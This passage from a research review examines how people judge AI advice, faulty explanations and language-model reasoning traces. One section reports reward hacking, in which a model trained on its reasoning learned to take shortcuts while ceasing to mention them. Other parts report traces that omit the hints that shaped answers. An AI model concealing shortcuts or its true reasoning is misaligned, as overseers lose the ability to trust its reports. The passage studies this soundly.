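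For 69 participants, the explanation was a short description of a bird, for example that it had a yellow belly and a grey head. The other 67 saw the three photographs from the AI's training data that were most similar to the bird in question. The researchers counted a description as wrong if it didn't fit the species the AI had named, and a set of photographs as wrong if at least two of the three showed other species. So when the AI named the wrong species, a description still counted as correct if it fit that species.

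The researchers also used a bird quiz to divide participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84% on it, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

Non-experts could name only 6 to 8% of the birds in the main task on their own, so nearly all their right answers came from accepting right advice. They identified 49.3% of the birds correctly with correct photographs, almost the same as the AI's 50%, but only 36.7% with wrong ones. Their RAIR, a measure of how much right advice they took up, was 0.26 lower with wrong photographs than with correct ones. Wrong descriptions lowered it by only 0.03, which could easily be chance.

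More surprisingly, when experts had first been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 57% of cases with wrong photographs but in only 29% with correct ones. Three matching photographs of the wrong species seem to have led many experts to abandon a right answer. Experts also followed right advice somewhat less often when the photographs were wrong (RAIR fell by 0.16, p = 0.10). With descriptions, the correctness of the explanation made no significant difference to experts' self-reliance.

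Morrison and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the photographs explains this pattern. Wrong sets often mixed species, which made the AI look unsure, while correct sets always showed a single species. One participant wrote that confident wording was appropriate "when all of the reference pictures match up". If they are right, people were judging the advice by whether the photographs matched, and this made them warier of both right and wrong advice.

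But wrong photographs could also show the right bird. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, and all three photographs showed Tennessee warblers. The researchers counted this explanation as wrong because it didn't match the AI's answer, but an expert who recognised the birds had good reason to reject the advice. Some of the experts' success with wrong photographs may therefore come from recognising the correct bird, rather than from noticing that the explanation was faulty. The percentages also come from few decisions. The 42 experts who saw photographs made at most 126 decisions of each kind, and the percentages include only those where the expert's first answer was right.

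Overall, experts raised their accuracy from 46–48% to 55–57% with the AI's help. They did better than the AI even on birds it explained wrongly, so faulty explanations did not rule out complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations. Some used words such as "definitely" or "clearly", some used "might be" or "appears to be", and some used neither. Tone had no measurable effect on reliance, unlike the first-person hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment. When asked about tone, 31 of the 136 participants said it should depend on how confident the AI was. In this experiment, tone didn't depend on the AI's confidence, so people had no reason to pay attention to tone.

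*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people who prefer words to pictures react differently to wrong explanations. The group sizes, quiz scores and accuracy figures match those of the earlier paper, so both describe the same 136 people. Participants who said they preferred words were 63.5% accurate with correct descriptions and 51.0% with wrong ones. For those who preferred pictures, the figures were 50.0% and 44.1%.

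People who pay more attention to text plausibly lose more when the text is wrong. But this comparison splits the 69 people who saw descriptions into four groups by preference, so each group is small. The figures are also inconsistent. With correct descriptions, the paper gives 63.5% for everyone who preferred words, but 60.7% for the experts among them and 50% for the non-experts, and a combined score can't be higher than the scores of both its parts.

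### What people learn from wrong reasons

A wrong explanation can do harm even when the person accepts correct advice, because the person may learn a false rule from it and apply that rule to later cases. Suppose an AI correctly labels a building Art Nouveau but explains that the style is known for zigzags and strict geometry, which are really signs of Art Deco. A student who accepts the label gets the answer right, and if a teacher confirms it, the student has more reason to believe the false rule. The mistake appears only when the student has to classify a building alone, and it can recur with every building that seems to fit the rule.

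Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, tested the effect of wrong explanations with 160 people and three architectural styles: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Participants read a description of each style and classified six buildings without AI. For the next 12 buildings, they were split into four groups of 40. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from the language model GPT-4o with no explanation, with a matching explanation, or with an explanation that did not fit the style the model had named. All participants then classified six more buildings without AI and described each style in their own words. A language model scored the descriptions.

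| After the AI was gone | No AI | Answers only | Answers with correct explanations | Answers with wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings classified correctly | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Score for describing the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

People who had seen wrong explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046). This is the best evidence in the experiment that wrong reasons damaged people's understanding. The difference between people who had seen wrong explanations and people who had worked without AI could be due to chance.

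The evidence from the final classifications is weaker. People who had seen wrong explanations scored nine points lower than those who had seen correct ones, or about half a building per person. The paper calls this difference significant, but its p-value is 0.085, above the usual limit of 0.05. People with wrong explanations did about as well as people with answers only, and better than people without AI. They had still seen 12 labelled buildings, which can teach someone to recognise a style even if the explanations are wrong. These figures suggest that wrong explanations hurt people's performance mainly by not teaching them what correct ones would have.

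Participants could also reopen the description of the styles while they worked with the AI, which may have protected some of them. In everyday use, people often have no such reference. On the other hand, the whole session took 15 minutes on average, so participants had to remember the false reasons for only a few minutes. Spitzer and colleagues cite psychological research in which misinformation continued to affect people's thinking after a correction, but nobody has retested these participants weeks later.

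### Explanations that misrepresent the AI

An expert can notice when a description doesn't fit a bird, but may be unable to tell when a heat map marks the wrong part of the data. Baer, Zhang and colleagues studied this kind of unfaithfulness in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), using a task in which prior knowledge was useless. They showed 200 people jagged lines on a graph and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would put each line in class A or class B. The answer depended on one short stretch of the line, which contained a peak for class A and a valley for class B. The rest of the line varied randomly, with peaks and valleys of similar size.

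For one group, a heat map marked the important stretch exactly. For the other groups, the researchers moved the marked area sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. Participants made 20 practice predictions and learned the AI's answer after each, then made 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Share of the marked area in the right place | AI's answers predicted correctly | People who could name the pattern |
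|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70%, most of the marked area was still in the right place, but people did little better than guessing. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups correctly predicted more than three-quarters of the answers. Moving from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could not establish whether 85% was worse than 100%. A moderately unfaithful explanation can be nearly as useless as a very unfaithful one, at least for readers with no other information.

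Some people built a coherent theory from the wrong part of the line, such as an upward or downward trend. People's ratings of the explanations, including how well they felt they understood the AI, were related to their performance only when the heat map was exact. Hospitals and companies that ask users whether an AI's explanations make sense may therefore get the least informative answers when the explanations are faulty.

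Even with an exact heat map, only 14 of 51 people could name the pattern, and many predicted the AI no better than chance. Baer and colleagues measured whether people could predict the AI, which is different from deciding when to follow it.

### Shuffled reasons for insulin doses

Doctors have medical knowledge to fall back on, so they should find it easy to dismiss an explanation that contradicts it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) included a small test of this. Eight doctors in China chose insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, first alone, then with an AI's recommended dose, and finally with both the dose and a list of the factors behind it, such as recent blood glucose readings. With genuine explanations, their doses were closer to a specialist panel's than when they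 worked alone, and their confidence rose.

In ten cases, the researchers replaced the genuine explanations with shuffled ones without warning the doctors. They randomly matched factors with contributions to the dose, so that the contribution of yesterday's blood glucose might appear beside the patient's age. Specialists checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to make medical sense.

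When the explanations were shuffled, the AI's help benefited the doctors less, and in some cases left them worse off. The four junior doctors, who had one to three years' experience, were affected most. The worse results suggest that some doctors did not ignore the shuffled explanations, since ignoring them should have left the doctors doing about as well as with the AI's dose alone.

It is less clear what went wrong, because He and colleagues measured the benefit with a score that combines the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence, and they do not report the two separately for these cases. The shuffled explanations may have led doctors to change good doses, or they may mainly have made doctors less confident in them. Keeping the right dose but feeling less confident would be a sensible reaction to a nonsensical explanation. The result for juniors also rests on only 40 decisions,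 from four doctors who each saw ten cases.

### Wrong advice in hiring

The opposite danger is that an explanation will lead people to accept wrong advice. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people played recruiters at a car company. They read 16 two-page CVs and decided whether each applicant met a list of criteria. Half of the applicants did. The advice was right for 12 of the CVs.

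Three of the experiments, with 791 students in total, tested explanations. In each, one group got no advice, another got the AI's verdict, and a third got the verdict with an explanation. In the first two, the explanation was a heat map over the words of the CV. In the last, it was bars showing how well the applicant met each criterion, green for criteria fully met and red for the others.

| Correct decisions | Heat map, 60 seconds per CV | Heat map, no time limit | Bars |
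|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 70.6% | 72.7% | 72.0% |
| Right advice | 78.4% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Wrong advice | 61.1% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| All advice, without explanation | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.6% |
| All advice, with explanation | 74.4% | 73.6% | 74.3% |

The rows for right and wrong advice combine people with and without explanations. People given wrong advice were about ten percentage points less accurate than people given no advice, and neither kind of explanation significantly changed this gap. In the researchers' statistical models, when the advice was wrong, heat maps raised the odds of a correct decision by 26% with the time limit and lowered them by 25% without it. The bars raised the odds by 7%. All three changes could be due to chance.

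The researchers had chosen the bars because they should make some errors obvious, such as when every bar is green but the AI calls the applicant unsuitable. But the bars did not measurably help people decide. People who saw wrong advice without an explanation were less sure of their decisions than people with no advice. Those who saw wrong advice with bars were about a third of a point more confident on a seven-point scale than those who saw it without them, so the bars seem to have removed a justified doubt. The bars made almost no difference to confidence when the advice was right.

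Cecil and colleagues did not separate correct from incorrect explanations for wrong advice, so their experiments can't show whether people responded differently to the two. They used students for these three experiments, but they had first compared students with people who worked in human resources and found that wrong advice misled both groups.

The same problem arises in medicine, in a trial by Jabbour and colleagues that the University of Michigan described. Some clinicians saw ratings from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, and these ratings misled them despite the heat maps. A heat map that marks an irrelevant part of the X-ray can expose a biased model only if the clinician notices that the part is irrelevant and understands that this undermines the rating.

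### When a bad explanation is a warning

Some people treat a bad explanation as a warning. The bird experts did when they saw mismatched photographs, and so did the readers in Genc and colleagues' study when an AI cited the word "left" as a sign of disease. Both problems were obvious at a glance. The shuffled insulin factors should have looked just as suspicious to a doctor, but they came with a dose that was usually sensible, and the doctors' reaction did not help them.

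That result points to a difficulty with such warnings. How strongly a wrong explanation suggests wrong advice depends on how often right advice also comes with a wrong explanation. The bird AI was right about 86% of the photographs from which the researchers chose their examples. Suppose, for illustration, that wrong explanations accompanied 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, about 17 right ones and 8 wrong ones would then have a wrong explanation. An answer with a wrong explanation would still be right about two-thirds of the time, even though wrong answers were three times as likely to have one. The bird experts were right less than half of the time on their own, so they would do better to accept such an answer unless they had another reason to doubt it.

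In the experiment, wrong explanations were equally common with right and wrong advice. A participant who rejected every answer with a wrong explanation would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. The design is therefore good for separating the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, but poor for judging whether it helps to distrust advice that comes with a wrong explanation. That depends on how closely errors in the explanations correlate with errors in the advice in a particular system, which a hospital or company could measure before showing the explanations to anyone.

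### What the four views predicted

The experiments with wrong explanations are an unusually direct test of the four views because they separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence.

| View | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations help people notice mistakes | A faulty explanation leads people to reject wrong advice | Experts did so with photographs of birds, but not with descriptions |
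| Explanations persuade whether or not they are right | Wrong explanations convince people as well as correct ones | Roughly true of descriptions, but not of photographs |
| People check when checking is worth the effort | People catch more errors when they have more time or the explanation is easier to check | Neither unlimited time nor simple bars helped people judge CVs |
| Evidence helps more than explanations | People judge advice better when they see evidence about the case | Photographs affected people more than descriptions did, for better and worse |

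The photographs are the clearest evidence against a strong version of the persuasion view, because people responded to which birds were shown and not only to the presence of an explanation. But the experts' reaction to correct photographs supports a more modest version. When the AI named the wrong species and the software found three good pictures of that species, the pictures misled experts into giving up right answers, even though every picture was genuine.

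This is also a problem for the view that evidence helps. Photographs are closer to evidence than a description is, but here the software chose them for their similarity by the AI's own measure. A reader who sees only examples that fit the advice cannot compare them with examples that fit another answer. Morrison and colleagues warn that comparing the photographs with the descriptions is not a fair test, since the two contained different information and were wrong in different ways. None of these experiments gave people confidence figures or tested what an independent source adds, so they leave most of this view untested. Participants in the architecture experiment could check the AI against a description of the styles, but the researchers did not compare them with people who did not have one.

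The CV experiments don't refute the effort view either. Removing the time limit gives people more time to check, but it doesn't make checking less tedious. A heat map shows which words influenced the AI, but the reader still has to check two pages against a list of criteria. The bars are harder to reconcile with the effort view, because they let people compare the AI's verdict with its own assessment in a few seconds, at least for errors where the two contradicted each other. The paper doesn't report how many errors were of this kind.

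Better tests would include all four combinations of right and wrong advice with correct and wrong explanations, but very few do. Spitzer and colleagues reviewed earlier research and listed ten works that paired correct explanations with right advice and ten that paired them with wrong advice. They found only three that paired wrong explanations with right advice and four that paired them with wrong advice. Baer and colleagues name just three earlier experiments that deliberately varied whether explanations were correct: the bird experiment, the architecture experiment, which concentrated on right advice, and a logic-puzzle experiment by Cabitza and colleagues, in which explanations that didn't fit the advice also misled people. Much of what researchers know about how the four combinations compare therefore comes from the bird experiment, in which 136 people each saw three birds for each combination.

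## Whether readers find errors in a language model's written reasoning

Most of the wrong explanations of birds, buildings and insulin doses were short enough to take in quickly. But a reasoning trace can run to many paragraphs, and one bad step in the middle can make the answer wrong. Readers can treat a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, or as an argument to check for themselves.

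### Why a trace may not show what produced the answer

Researchers often test whether a trace is faithful by adding a misleading hint to a question and selecting the cases where the hint changes the model's answer. A faithful trace would mention the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 of these cases. The trace mentioned the hint in 88% of them, but the final answer did so in only 33%. In 11.8% of cases, neither mentioned it. The gap was wider for one model in *Lie to Me* (2026), which acknowledged hints in 93% of its traces and none of its answers.

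The figures for traces may be too high. In the first study, a trace counted if it contained keywords from the hint, even if it never stated that the model relied on the hint. In the second, two automatic methods of scoring faithfulness gave 69.7% and 82.6%.

The text in a model's reasoning trace affects its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into three models' traces to steer them away from something they otherwise included in over 99% of their answers. The share that included it fell by 73 to 92 percentage points.

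Readers are poor at identifying which sentences in a model's written reasoning influenced later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 people with university degrees 50 multiple-choice questions about a model's written reasoning on simple maths problems. Each question marked one sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences the model had depended on when writing it. The correct answer was the sentence whose removal changed what the model wrote. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

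In one example, the problem was how far James runs in a week, and the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" affected the marked sentence, but removing an earlier sentence that gave the length of the sprints did not. This is a harsh test because the problem also gave the length, and a filler sentence can change what a model writes next without changing its calculation. The result shows that people can't trace the influence of one sentence on another, but they may still understand why the model reached its final answer.

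Even an unfaithful trace can help if, as Fok and Weld argue, the reader can use it to verify the answer. When the trace is a long argument, the reader must be able to find its errors to do this.

### Contradictions, inventions and missing steps

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with moral scenarios, each consisting of an image and a short description. A language model wrote a step-by-step argument that the behaviour in each scenario was acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers left some arguments intact. In others, they removed an important step, rewrote a step to contradict the rest, or added a detail that was in neither the image nor the description.

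Each of 800 people recruited online saw one argument and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system. Half of the verdicts were wrong, meaning they conflicted with the labels in the scenarios' source dataset.

| Readers who reported an error | All verdicts | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
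| Argument with no planted error | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Readers noticed about two-thirds of the contradictions and invented details but well under half of the missing steps. Their d′, which measures how well they told flawed arguments from intact ones after allowing for false alarms, was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.7 for missing steps.

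When the verdict was wrong, people reported more errors of every kind, but they also reported far more errors in intact arguments. Their d′ for contradictions was about 1.5 with wrong verdicts and 1.9 with right ones. A verdict they disliked seems to have made people more suspicious but no better at telling flawed arguments from intact ones. Some of their false alarms were reasonable, since a person who rejects a moral verdict has grounds to think something in the argument for it is wrong.

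Park and colleagues conclude that people's trust depends more on whether they agree with the verdict than on the quality of the reasoning. Ratings of agreement and trust were correlated (r = 0.82), and people who missed an error trusted the system more than those who noticed it (3.12 versus 1.99 on a seven-point scale). The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that agreement made people careless.

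The reasoning itself also affected readers' judgments. Planting a contradiction in an argument lowered average trust from 3.23 to 2.33 and agreement from 4.21 to 3.52. A missing step had a much smaller effect, lowering trust to 2.86 and agreement to 4.00.

The researchers also varied the tone of the arguments. People reported errors in 50.4% of arguments with hedges like "might", 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of those with phrases like "without doubt". Tone made no measurable difference to agreement or trust. Park and colleagues say that confident wording suppressed error detection. However, the percentages appear to include intact arguments, because the average for the three kinds of flawed argument alone is about 58%. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, including errors that weren't there.

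Readers may have filled in some of the missing steps themselves, as writers usually expect them to, so not every gap they overlooked was a failure of attention. But participants were asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Someone reading a chatbot's reasoning at work gets no such prompt and may notice fewer errors.

Missing steps were also the most common fault in the unedited arguments by six models that Park and colleagues examined. They report that roughly 56 to 68% of the arguments had a missing step, but these figures are probably percentages of the errors, because they also report that only 23% of the arguments by one of these models contained any error.

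Automatic checkers have similar trouble, but they find many more errors when given specific instructions. When the researchers asked a model the same general question they had asked people, it found 31% of the missing steps. With definitions of the three kinds of error, it found 79%, and its rate of false alarms stayed at 20%. When told to look specifically for missing premises, it found 90%, but it also reported errors in half of the intact arguments. People might benefit from such definitions too, but the researchers didn't give them any.

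### Shortcuts that the model doesn't mention

Training can make a model leave more out of its reasoning. Developers reward models for good results, and a model can learn to earn the reward by a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. If the reward also depends on the model's written reasoning, the model can learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

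Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results of one such training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to reward hacking appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that training on the reasoning taught the model to stop mentioning the shortcuts it was still taking. The run was small and not part of any production model.

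These omissions are probably even harder to detect than the ones in Park and colleagues' experiment, where a careful reader could notice that the conclusion didn't follow from the remaining steps. A trace that leaves out a shortcut may still read as a complete and sensible argument, so the reader would have to inspect the solution itself to find the problem.

Developers can also train on a model's reasoning by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic did this in about 8% of training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview. ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace.) The mistake makes a trace that shows no misbehaviour weaker evidence that the model behaved well, though it doesn't prove that this model conceals anything.

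### Judging answers that are too hard to check

Readers usually look for errors in a model's reasoning to decide whether to accept its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied that decision using maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who would know enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

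The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation with reasons it might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

The paper reports precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Because half of the answers were right, these are enough to calculate how often people accepted wrong ones:

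acceptance of wrong answers = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

With full traces, for example, this is 76.0% × 0.421 / 0.579 = 55%. The last two rows of the table use signal detection theory's measures of discrimination and readiness to accept.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 60.9% | 76.0% | 64.6% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
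| Accepted wrong answers | 53% | 55% | 52% | 58% | 47% |
| Correct judgements | 53.8% | 60.4% | 56.2% | 58.3% | 60.4% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Readiness (c; lower means readier to accept) | −0.18 | −0.42 | −0.21 | −0.44 | −0.19 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people given full traces told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people given two-sided explanations, and made exactly as many correct judgements. The traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only about two. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures, in which traces didn't raise acceptance of wrong answers at all (54.2% without an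 explanation, 54.0% with a trace).

Among the answers people accepted, 41.9% were wrong for those who saw traces and 47.3% for those who saw only the answers. The paper calls this share "false trust" and states that traces increased it, which contradicts these figures.

Traces did, however, make people more willing to accept answers, while two-sided explanations left them about as cautious as they were with no explanation. Which is better depends on how often the model is right. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would judge about 73% of its answers correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided explanations. Two-sided explanations would then be preferable only if accepting a wrong answer did at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could be true of a drug dose but is unlikely to be true of a homework problem.

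All of these comparisons are uncertain, because each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones and the researchers report no significance tests. Gaps of six to eight points, such as the one between traces and two-sided explanations on wrong answers, could easily be chance. The 15-point rise in acceptance of right answers is somewhat less likely to be. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that either format helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones, and it gives no good reason to rank one format above the other.

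After each problem, people also rated whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which another model had written afterwards, but for 56.5% of the traces. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. Their judgments of the answers were less accurate when they found the trace helpful, at 55.8% correct compared with 66.7%.

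A confusing trace was a weak sign of a wrong answer. By these figures, about 56% of answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones. Yet people accepted nearly all answers when they found the trace helpful and rejected most when they didn't. Among traces they found helpful, they accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, so they caught few errors when a trace seemed clear.

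Two-sided explanations also have a weakness, because a model can produce objections to any answer. For one calculus problem that DeepSeek R1 had solved correctly, the reasons for doubt were mostly possible mistakes that the model hadn't made, such as forgetting to halve a result. A reader who can't do the calculus can't tell that the model avoided them. This may be why people with two-sided explanations accepted fewer right answers than people with traces. The objections would be more useful if they were noticeably weaker when the answer was right.

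### Shorter, longer and more structured reasoning

Most users never see a full trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that mainstream products such as ChatGPT often hide the intermediate steps. Palod and colleagues included summaries in their experiment because companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show something like them. Participants' judgements were correct 56.2% of the time with summaries and 60.4% with full traces, though the difference could be due to chance.

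The effect of shortening the reasoning may depend on what the reader knows. People who thought they might be able to solve a problem given more time judged 61.7% of answers correctly with full traces and 51.8% with summaries. People who said they immediately knew the answer did better with summaries (79.2%) than with full traces (63.6%). Knowledgeable readers may need only the main steps, while others may rely on the false starts and expressions of doubt that summaries leave out. But the group who said they knew the answer was small, and it did just as well with no reasoning (80.0%) as with summaries.

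These results are consistent with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The long explanations in that study justified an answer, whereas a trace also contains the model's working. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to whether extra text will help.

The structure of written reasoning is easier to study when the answer stays the same. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then planted a single error in some of the reasoning traces. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, identified which step was wrong, if any, and later chose their favourite format.

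| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct traces | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| The most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
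| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

Readers located the most errors and raised the fewest false alarms with plain text. Lim and colleagues contrast this with people's preference for plans and smaller problems. Those two formats were together the favourites of 24 people, but only 13 people chose plans, compared with 11 who chose plain text. People also rated plain text highest for ease of understanding and for how much they would rely on it. The formats people liked therefore differed less from the ones that helped them than Lim and colleagues suggest.

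Plain text's advantage over plans is clearest in locating errors. The evidence on false alarms is weak because each person judged each format only once in this part of the experiment, and the rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would fit two false alarms in 26 judgements and five in 24. Plain text was barely better than smaller problems at helping people locate errors. The comparison between formats wasn't entirely even, because the researchers planted errors in factual problems only for smaller problems and templates.

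A plan might hinder checking because the reader has to check the plan, the calculation and whether the two match, while the plan adds no reason to believe the answer. People noticed changes of approach slightly more often with plans (60%) and templates (64%) than with plain text (58%), but they agreed less about which step led most directly to the answer. Headings and stages can make an argument look organised without showing which step the rest depends on.

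These traces averaged fewer than four steps, and each person saw six versions of the same problem, which made comparison easier than it would be in ordinary use. Finding 95.5% of the planted errors in them is weak evidence that readers would find a real one in several pages of reasoning. Lim and colleagues planted only false premises and wrong calculations, which give readers something definite to find. They offered "missing reasoning step" as a possible answer but never planted one, so the experiment didn't test whether plain text helps readers notice missing steps, the errors that Park and colleagues' readers missed most often.

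## Whether experience, expertise and incentives improve calibration

People who can't find the error in an argument might still learn from experience which advice to doubt. They can do this only if the errors follow a pattern they can recognise and they find out about enough errors to notice it.

Suppose pneumonia software is right on 95 of 100 X-rays, and three of its five errors are on the 20 X-rays taken with a portable machine. If a doctor uses it for 20 X-rays, there is a 36% chance that it makes no errors. After 100, she may notice that portable X-rays cause trouble, but only if she learns which X-rays the software got wrong. If she misses a pneumonia and sends the patient home, she may never hear about it. Even if she notices the pattern, it only tells her which X-rays to check, because the software is still right on 17 of the 20 portable ones. Such patterns are harder to learn with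 more accurate software, because it makes fewer errors.

### Feedback and early errors

Results from Bansal and colleagues' book-review task and Li and Steyvers's dot task both suggest that people learn something from feedback, but neither experiment had a comparison group that received no feedback.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tracked people's trust in a simulated AI over 30 decisions. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. After each decision, participants learned whether they and the AI had been right, then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 64 to 71% of the time. Its errors were more common when it showed low confidence but otherwise random, so people could not learn to doubt it on particular types of question.

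People's trust correlated only loosely (0.43) with a running average of the AI's results, weighted toward recent ones. It correlated even less (0.25) with the difference between the AI's accuracy and their own, though that difference matters more for deciding whose answer to take.

Higher trust was in turn associated with more reliance on the next case. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses they had first disagreed with, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the right ones when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures pool decisions by different doctors, so they may partly reflect more trusting doctors accepting more advice in general, rather than each doctor's reliance changing with their trust.

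There is less evidence on whether trust recovers after an error. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which trust fell quickly after errors and was hard to restore fully, but its own experiment didn't test this. In that experiment, 22 doctors in China diagnosed 40 lung cases with a conversational AI that was more reliable in some sets of five cases than in others. The AI explained its diagnoses with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text.

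| | More reliable AI | Less reliable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Average trust (out of 5) | 4.66 | 2.72 |
| Average time per case | 88 seconds | 102 seconds |

The doctors noticed the difference in reliability and caught most of the extra errors. If the less reliable AI was wrong in one case out of five, they must have corrected more than three-quarters of its mistakes. It probably helped that they had up to 90 seconds with each patient's records before they saw the advice, and chose from only three diagnoses. The format of the explanation had no significant effect on accuracy, although doctors trusted highlighted text most (4.17) and tables least (3.02). How far trust fell is uncertain, because the reported spread of ratings for the more reliable AI is barely possible on a five-point scale. The doctors rated their trust only after each set of cases, so the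 averages can't show how trust changed after a particular error.

In the tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) made the AI's first five suggestions correct so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in it. People can also gain confidence in an AI without any feedback. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, ten of the 302 participants said they had started to rely on the AI because it agreed with their first few judgements. The task was to spot fake hotel reviews. People do little better than chance at this, so the AI's agreement was almost no evidence that it was right.

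### Explanations that depend on trust

If people accept too many of an AI's answers when they trust it and too few when they don't, the AI could adjust what it shows them. Srinivasan and Thomason tested a system that gave reasons for its answer when a person's trust was 4 or lower, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Otherwise, it showed only the answer and a confidence figure.

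When trust was low, supporting reasons reduced the rejection of correct advice by 13 to 31% and raised accuracy by 10 to 19%, depending on the task. When trust was high, reasons for doubt reduced the acceptance of incorrect advice by 10 to 23% and raised accuracy by 8 to 20%. Showing either kind of explanation every time helped less, and always showing supporting reasons made doctors less accurate. A ten-second pause before people could answer also reduced overreliance when trust was high. But when trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not lead people to accept more correct advice.

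The approach also worked with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. When their trust was low or high, people were right in 67.8% of the cases where they had first disagreed with the model, compared with 58.4% for people who saw only its answer and confidence.

These gains are probably less certain than they look. The system's explanations can change people's later trust, so the low-trust moments in the two groups may involve different sorts of people. The system also needs a measure of how much a person trusts it. The researchers asked participants after every decision, which would soon annoy people at work, and their attempts to infer trust from past decisions and outcomes worked poorly.

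Low trust may also be deserved. If someone rates their trust in a poor AI at 3 out of 10, showing them more arguments for its answers could do harm. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that later systems should compare a person's trust with how good the AI is.

### Doctors and tutors

Experts should be better at spotting wrong advice because they can compare it with what they know. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician diagnosed eight patients using chest X-rays, short case descriptions and advice, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

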